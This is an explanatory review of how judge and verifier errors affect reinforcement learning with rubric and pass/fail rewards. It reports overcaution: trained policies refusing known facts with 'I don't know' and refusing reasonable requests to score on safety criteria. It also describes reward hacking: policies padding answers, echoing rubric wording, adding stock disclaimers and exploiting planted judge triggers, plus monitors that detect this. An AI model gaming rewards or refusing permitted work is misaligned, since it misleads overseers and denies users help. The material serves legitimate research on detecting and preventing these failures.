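Errors that depend on style or length can favor some responses over others that meet just as many criteria. Suppose the judge accepts unmet criteria 5% of the time in short responses and 30% of the time in long ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria in both. If a short and a long response each meet half their criteria, the short one averages 0.50 and the long one 0.625. With eight criteria, a short response has to meet six to outscore, on average, a long one that meets four. Adding criteria reduces random noise in the scores but doesn't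 narrow this gap, so the policy gets a clearer signal that longer responses score higher.

### Eight criteria under two rules

With eight equally weighted criteria and a judge that randomly errs on 5% of met criteria and 5% of unmet ones, a perfect response averages 0.95 under the weighted sum, and a response that misses one criterion averages 0.84. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the perfect response passes only if the judge gets all eight verdicts right, which happens 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The response that misses one criterion passes 3.5% of the time, when the judge wrongly accepts that criterion and makes no other mistake.

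The effect of a longer rubric depends on the rule.

| Criteria | Sum: standard deviation for a perfect response | Sum: average cost of missing one criterion | All-or-nothing: perfect response passes | All-or-nothing: response missing one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.900 | 95% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 66% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 21% | 1.1% |

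More criteria therefore do mean more noise in all-or-nothing scoring, where a judge that is right 95% of the time on each criterion fails most responses that meet all 20 criteria in a rubric. When the score is a sum, the effect depends on how much the responses differ. If one response meets a quarter more of the criteria than another, a longer rubric separates them more reliably. If they differ by a single criterion, a longer rubric makes the difference harder to detect, because each criterion's share of the score shrinks faster than the noise does.

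Summing the criteria can reverse the order of two responses more often than all-or-nothing scoring does, though it loses less of the signal to ties. With eight criteria, the sum ranks a perfect response above one that misses a criterion 72% of the time, ties them 22% of the time and reverses them 5% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring ranks them correctly 64% of the time, ties them 35% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. This lends some support to He and colleagues' suspicion that the share of criteria met is the noisier reward.

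### When a noisy pass/fail reward still teaches

All-or-nothing scoring with a fallible judge produces a binary reward with errors in it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO responds to such a reward. They summarise the errors in one number,

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. If the policy gives a wrong response with probability *p*, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ(*p*), where σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In a simplified model of training, *p* then changes at the rate

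$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. When *J* is above 0, wrong responses die out. When it is 0, the policy drifts, and when it is below 0, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B as it learned to write Python programs, and accuracy on held-out problems switched from rising to falling as *J* crossed zero.

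The title refers to the prediction that noise changes the rate of learning but not its end point, provided *J* is positive, though the delay can be long. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. Late in training, cutting that share to a hundredth of its current level would mean extending the run to ten times its current length in the first case and a hundred times in the second.

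Real training runs stop well before then. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the scores from the programming experiment at *J* = 0.3. The policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The survey also notes that training is no longer guaranteed to reach the same end point if it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then settles at a level that depends on *J*, and further training may not close the gap.

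In the eight-criterion example, *J* for distinguishing a perfect response from one that misses a criterion is 0.66 minus 0.035, or about 0.63. Random errors of this size would slow training with an all-or-nothing reward but not reverse it.

### Are false positives worse?

The programming scores suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do at the same *J*. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false positives limit the quality a system can reach, while false negatives only delay reaching it.

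Their proof concerns best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* responses and a binary reward model picks one that it accepts. Let *p* now stand for the share of responses that are correct. With false positives but no false negatives, the chance that the selected response is correct approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\text{FP}}$$

as *N* grows. If 30% of responses are correct and the reward model accepts 10% of the wrong ones, this limit is 81%, however many responses the model writes. With false negatives alone, the limit is 100%, since some correct response eventually gets through and nothing wrong does. The theorem treats each error separately. When both occur, false negatives lower the limit too, because they remove correct responses from the accepted pool. Adding a false-negative rate of 20% to the example brings it down to 77%.

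The cap doesn't carry over directly to training, because training changes *p*. If the policy learned to answer correctly 81% of the time and the verifier kept the same error rates, the limit for the next round of selection would be about 98%. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' prediction that random errors don't determine the end point. A lasting cap requires the false-positive rate to rise as the policy improves, which can happen when the errors follow a pattern.

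Agrawal and colleagues give a reason to expect many false positives from models that score individual reasoning steps. In PRM800K, a standard training set for such models, annotators marked 73.1% of steps as correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions were correct, because a wrong solution usually contains many sound steps before its first error. Models trained on such data accept too many wrong steps. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps on a benchmark but only 31% of wrong ones.

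### Correcting the reward for known errors

If the error rates are known, a designer can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do so. Backward correction inverts the formula for the expected score:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}}$$

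Here *r̃* is the verifier's reward. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. These rewards average 1 over correct responses and 0 over wrong ones. When errors are frequent, the denominator is small and the correction magnifies the noise.

Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1. When FN is 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong responses, a wrong response has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The update lowers the probability of wrong responses, and correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

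Both corrections must be applied after GRPO normalises rewards within the group. Backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so normalising afterwards would cancel it.

Cai and colleagues tested forward correction on real grading errors in mathematics. A rule-based program checked the final answers, and TinyV, a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters, reviewed some of the answers that the program rejected. They used these reviews to keep updating an estimate of the program's false-negative rate. The figures are average accuracy on six benchmarks.

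| Policy | Untrained | Program only | Judge only | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Every policy did worse with the judge as the only reward than with the program, and the Llama policy ended up worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi give the error rates behind this result on the benchmark MATH-500. The program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Letting the judge overturn the program's rejections also lowered the average for three of the four policies, probably because the judge accepted wrong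 answers as well as correct ones that the program had rejected.

Forward correction beat the program alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but the theory doesn't fully explain why. Its two weights equal the verifier's reward minus a constant, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected direction of a policy-gradient update, and when errors are random, the uncorrected reward already gives the right expected direction. The gain may come from replacing GRPO's group mean and standard deviation with a fixed baseline. Consistent with this, results barely changed when Cai and colleagues gave the method false-negative rates from 10% to 30% instead of the true 20%. A run with an arbitrary fixed baseline could settle the question.

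The correction also helped when errors depended on the format of the answer. In that test, a simulated verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in unusual formats, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6 without correction, below its untrained score, and 31.9 with forward correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the correction failed in another study where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

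### Errors with a pattern

The main conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* is that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the question or the wording. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, and exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

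Policies can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%. It also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another study, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

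Exploitable false positives can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on arithmetic problems with a checker altered to accept any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an intact checker. When the checker instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward, multiplied by how often the policy used it before training, since training can't reinforce the use of a flaw that the policy never comes across.

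A policy cannot exploit every systematic error. One set of unit tests that let some wrong programs pass inflated a policy's training reward by 8.37 points, but the policy's accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20.

A judge's error rates measured before training may not hold during it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of judges that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers these judges caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. They also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could cause the same shift.

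The evidence also comes mostly from one model family and from mathematical tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Results from this benchmark may therefore overstate how much reward noise a policy can tolerate.

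### How accurate does a judge need to be?

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a different judge in each run. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges with accuracies of 61.0% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 81.1% (Qwen3-1.7B) on that benchmark made the policy worse than it was before training, while those with accuracies of 92.0% (Qwen3-4B) and 94.8% (gpt-oss-20b) improved it.

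No judge fell between 81% and 92%, so the experiment can't locate a threshold within that range. Yan and colleagues show the results as training curves and conclude only that weak judges may even harm a policy.

The result also shows that a judge's accuracy alone doesn't determine how its errors affect training. Half the responses in the benchmark are correct, so *J* equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The judge with 81.1% accuracy therefore has a *J* of 0.62, well inside the range where random errors should only slow learning. If that judge made the policy worse, its errors during training were either much more frequent than on the benchmark or not random.

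All these judges could see the reference answer and only had to decide whether the final result matched it. Without the reference, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 92.0% to 74.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 95.8% to 78.9%. None of the twelve judges that Yan and colleagues tested this way exceeded 80.2%. A rubric criterion that states the required fact gives the judge a similar reference.

### What a policy inherits from its judge

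False negatives can also do lasting damage if they are concentrated in one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. They varied the grader across 814 runs.

With lenient judges, the policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At one setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted only the 35% of answers that it rated most likely to be correct. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. It still named the capitals of almost all present-day countries.

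The cause was the judge's rejection of a few correct answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that the policy answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Since "I don't know" earned 0.5, refusing these questions earned more than answering them. To confirm this, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. When none of the twelve were rejected, the policy refused 31% of new questions about former capitals it knew. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were. With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as matched the answer key, the share rose from 5% to 90%.

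When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy still answered 94% of the questions about capitals correctly. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because policies trained with random rejections refused about as many questions, but those refusals were spread across other subjects. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

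Wrongly accepted answers had much less effect on new questions than on the training questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised individual answers. However, a grader's preference for a form of answer carried over to new questions. In all eight runs with graders that favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions.

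False positives and false negatives both affect the policy's responses to new questions if they depend on something the policy can detect in the question or in its own response, such as the subject or the length. False positives may therefore not be the only dangerous kind of error.

Correct verdicts about individual answers also generalize little to new questions. Even policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if too few agreed. Yue and Vance therefore tried using this kind of agreement vote as the grader, without labels or a judge. The resulting policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former capitals whose answers they knew.

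They did not establish whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing. A rubric reward usually gives no credit for "I don't know", so when the judge wrongly rejects a criterion, the policy earns nothing for that criterion whether or not it covers the subject, and there is less incentive to drop the subject. Pitfalls are more likely to cause trouble. If the judge keeps mistaking sound advice about a drug for an error, the policy earns more by not mentioning the drug.

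### The price of judging

Many ways of reducing errors involve more judging, which can already take up a large part of the computation used in training. Yan and colleagues note that when a judge writes out its reasoning, checking a response takes about as much computation as generating it.

A run in Yue and Vance's study had 120 steps, each with 32 questions and eight responses per question, so a judge made up to 30,720 calls. Using a separate call for each criterion in a 30-item rubric would raise that to 921,600. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for 95,000 verdicts from a small commercial judge, and at that price the run would cost around $116 to judge. Longer responses or a more expensive judge would raise the cost in proportion.

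Asking for all the verdicts in one call means the judge doesn't have to reread the question and response for each criterion. Suppose the question and response together take 1,200 tokens and each of eight criteria takes 40. Separate calls process 9,920 input tokens, and a single call processes 1,520. But in a single call, the judge's overall impression of a response may influence all eight verdicts, so its errors average out less. If errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of a perfect response's score rises from 0.077 to 0.136, and adding more criteria can't bring it below 0.119. Separate calls don't guarantee independent errors either, because the same model reads the same response each time.

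Another option is to judge each criterion several times. With three independent verdicts and a majority vote, a 5% error rate falls to 0.7%, and a perfect response to an eight-item rubric passes all-or-nothing scoring 94% of the time instead of 66%. This triples the number of judge calls, and it doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

A smaller judge costs less to run but may be less accurate. Yan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy on ordinary responses and on a harder set on which several strong judges had disagreed. Developers trained the last three judges in the table specifically to compare answers with a reference.

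| Judge | Parameters | Ordinary responses | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 3 billion | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 32 billion | 92.6% | 87.9% |

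Increasing model size from 4 to 120 billion parameters adds less than 4 points on ordinary responses. Specialised training matters more on the harder set, where the 3-billion-parameter verifier beats the 8-billion-parameter general model by almost 14 points. He et al. similarly trained their own verifier for rubric criteria.

A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a much better policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a larger verifier made a big difference, raising the best reward a policy reached from 0.704 with 4 billion parameters to 0.871 with 30 billion.

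When a program can decide most cases, calling the judge only for the rest takes less computation. In one study in the survey, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge reviewed only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved the policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A different combination of rules and a judge added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. With rubrics, a program can likewise replace the judge for criteria it can check, such as word limits.

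## How do models exploit rubric rewards?

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. The judge may credit a response for something it doesn't contain, or the judge may assess every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A more accurate judge reduces the first problem but not the second.

Suppose a rubric for advice on treating a burned hand requires the response to recommend cooling the burn under running water for 20 minutes. A judge that accepts "hold it under the tap for a moment" has made an error. If the response gives the full 20 minutes and then recommends putting butter on the burn, the judge is right to award the point, but no criterion subtracts anything for the harmful advice.

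### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at the data company Scale AI, and three of them, including Gunjal, also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics from *RubricHub*. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, and kept all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge, and Gunjal and colleagues had used it too.

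A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the training judges by comparing each candidate's grades with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly accepts: medicine | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science |
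|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The paper calls its error figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, because the three figures for each subject add up to 100 apart from rounding. The chance that a judge accepts an unmet criterion is therefore higher than the reported false-positive rate. The untrained policy met about 29% of its medical criteria. If that share also holds for these answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones. Youden's index would then be about 0.62, and random errors at that level would slow training without making it fail.

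### Credit for what isn't there

To see what training taught the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test questions in each subject. For criterion *k* of question *i*, let *N*ᵢₖ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let *U*ᵢₖ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With rubric weights *w*ᵢₖ, the exploitation rate is

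$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

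With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's reward kept rising, while the panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy learns no new ways to exploit the judge. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, chance and the judge's ordinary errors account for a larger share of the new credits. The starting rate of 39% should also be compared with the error rate before training, when, by the estimate above, about a third of all GPT-4o-mini's medical credits were wrong. The widening gap between the judge's reward and the panel's is better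 evidence of exploitation than how high the exploitation rate is.

The low rates under GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because part of the remaining 15–28% may be disagreement between equally good graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (a macro-F1 of 80, compared with 79 to 81), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the experts might therefore side with either.

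HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides an outside check on the medical policies. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6. The paper reports that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores it lists give 19%. That policy still finished well above its starting score, so exploitation removed only part of the improvement on HealthBench.

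### Three errors that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 described each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented and use the burned hand case.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the response contains |
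|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to cool the burn for 20 minutes and to take off any rings | Only the advice about cooling |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns against putting ice on the burn | "Use cool water", with no mention of ice |
| Accepting something related but imprecise | 29.4% | Says that a burn bigger than the person's hand needs hospital treatment | "Serious burns may need medical attention" |

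The judge's most common specific error, in about a third of all cases, was accepting a criterion when the response included only one of two required elements. It did so despite instructions to accept a criterion only if the response met every part.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the policy wrote more and more text of the kind that judges tend to misread, rather than settling on one trick. The classification assumes that the panel was right, and GPT-5.4, which explained the errors, was on that panel.

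### Planting a flaw in the judge

Natural judge errors are hard to study because nobody knows in advance what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known flaws to the reward. They used an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was a set of favoured words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the response itself or a fixed three-part format.

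They trained Qwen3-4B with one such flaw at a time, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while its ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which this began. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means successful responses contained the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

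| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy started exploiting a flaw sooner when the feature that triggered it was correlated with good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues reason that training then reinforces the feature together with the useful content around it. The six runs can't separate this explanation from others, such as how often the policy used the feature before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the other two flaws went unexploited because their features were too rare, which fits the earlier finding that training can't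 reinforce a feature the policy never produces.

The flaws that took longest to find did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with a judge that had no planted flaw. Its score after training was 44.4 when the judge favoured certain words, 43.2 when the judge favoured warm closings, and 36.1 when the judge favoured self-praise. Rewarding self-praise also caused the largest loss on IFBench, where the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, possibly because self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses from the start, so rewarding it pulled the policy away from the task.

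A fixed bonus for one feature is cruder than a real judge's preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the features least associated with success still took longest to find. Self-praise is a realistic feature to reward, because He and colleagues had to add a criterion against long self-evaluations to every rubric in their training method.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

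To study what rubrics leave out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

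| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The overall rating fell in all four main runs, but it fell less with a stronger judge. As rated by GPT-5.4, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively.

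Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining loss to what the rubrics check. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented facts, carried 8.6%.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
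|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A response that met every presence criterion and failed every absence criterion would score at least 0.90. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can supply by adding "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer. The imbalance was partly deliberate. *RubricHub* left out penalties because its judge applied negative criteria poorly. This reduced judge errors but probably widened the gap in the rubric.

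The instructions for judges who grade without a rubric make the trained model look somewhat worse. These judges must count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. An answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest mark for factual correctness, however many true claims it contains. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more presence criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The lower rating therefore partly reflects longer answers rather than a higher rate of error, although a patient who reads more false statements is still worse off.

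On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The paper links the weaker pattern to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on them and these judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

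Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They trained each configuration only once. The panel's models may miss the same flaws as the training judges, and no person compared the trained and untrained answers. Because Mahmoud and colleagues never trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics, the link between presence criteria and lower quality is only a correlation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to testing causation. Adding one criterion about relevance and scope recovered part of the appropriateness that its medical policies, including ProRubric's, had lost.

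Longer answers are not inevitable either, as the best checkpoint in *Autorubric* gave shorter ones.

### Obeying the words of a rubric

In their survey, Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose. They attribute it to ambiguity and underspecification in ordinary language. A word such as "helpful" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on what the user needs. A criterion is underspecified if it names a quality without defining it.

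Models can exploit rubric rewards in at least three ways. In verbosity exploitation, the model pads a response to look complete. In criterion bleeding, it satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing reasonable requests in order to be safe. In surface pattern matching, it repeats the rubric's vocabulary, as in "I have ensured safety", without doing what the words describe.

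These exploits need different fixes. Surface pattern matching works only if the judge mistakes saying something was done for doing it, so a better judge would stop it. A padded answer may meet every criterion it gets credit for, so a better judge might not lower its score. Criterion bleeding can occur even with a perfect judge and a complete rubric, if the weights make refusing earn more reward than helping.

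Shan and Shao present the three forms as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Their main cases of verbosity and surface matching come from the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, so these cases don't independently confirm that study. For criterion bleeding, they cite *Constitutional AI*, where overtraining produced harsh refusals and stock phrases. This example is an analogy because the reward came from a preference model rather than a rubric.

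### Signs during training

The training judge's reward rose almost to the end of every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, so it gave no reason to stop early. Because also grading each checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, the researchers propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge.

They put the rubric *C* into the policy's own prompt, sample ten responses to each question, and calculate how much less likely the policy would be to write the same text without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

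$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

where *x* is the question and *y* a response written with the rubric in view. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards 0 as the policy comes to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, at about the time the panel's reward stopped rising.

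In the same experiment, much of the score depended on knowing what to include. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel in medicine, about twice the best score the weak-judge policy reached without it. Rubrics often state the required facts, so a model that sees the rubric can copy them.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks exploitation with a second judge instead. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another family regrades the policy's answers, and the researchers count the criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger one rejected. Unlike the exploitation rate, this count isn't limited to newly credited criteria.

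None of these measures can detect what a rubric leaves out, because they all use the rubric as the standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, the self-internalization gap kept improving until the end, but the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

A monitor could look for changes in the text of the responses instead of relying on the rubric's verdicts. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early and late responses, and runs its own analyses to find when exploitation began. It could see the total reward but not the planted bonus. Across the six affected runs, its best version's estimates were off from the reference points by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents. A simpler monitor that read samples from fixed steps failed to detect exploitation in three of the six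 runs. Each run had only one planted flaw, which is easier to find than separating several natural ones.

### Are pass/fail rewards safer?

A program that runs unit tests checks what the code actually outputs, so it avoids the errors judges make when they read code and infer output it never printed. It can still reward incorrect code if the tests are incomplete. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that runs only the tests the model can see, or that accepts printed text as proof of a working function. The paper suggests searching for such defects before training by feeding the verifier deliberately wrong outputs.

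Incomplete tests are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two collections of software tasks used in reinforcement learning. Between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

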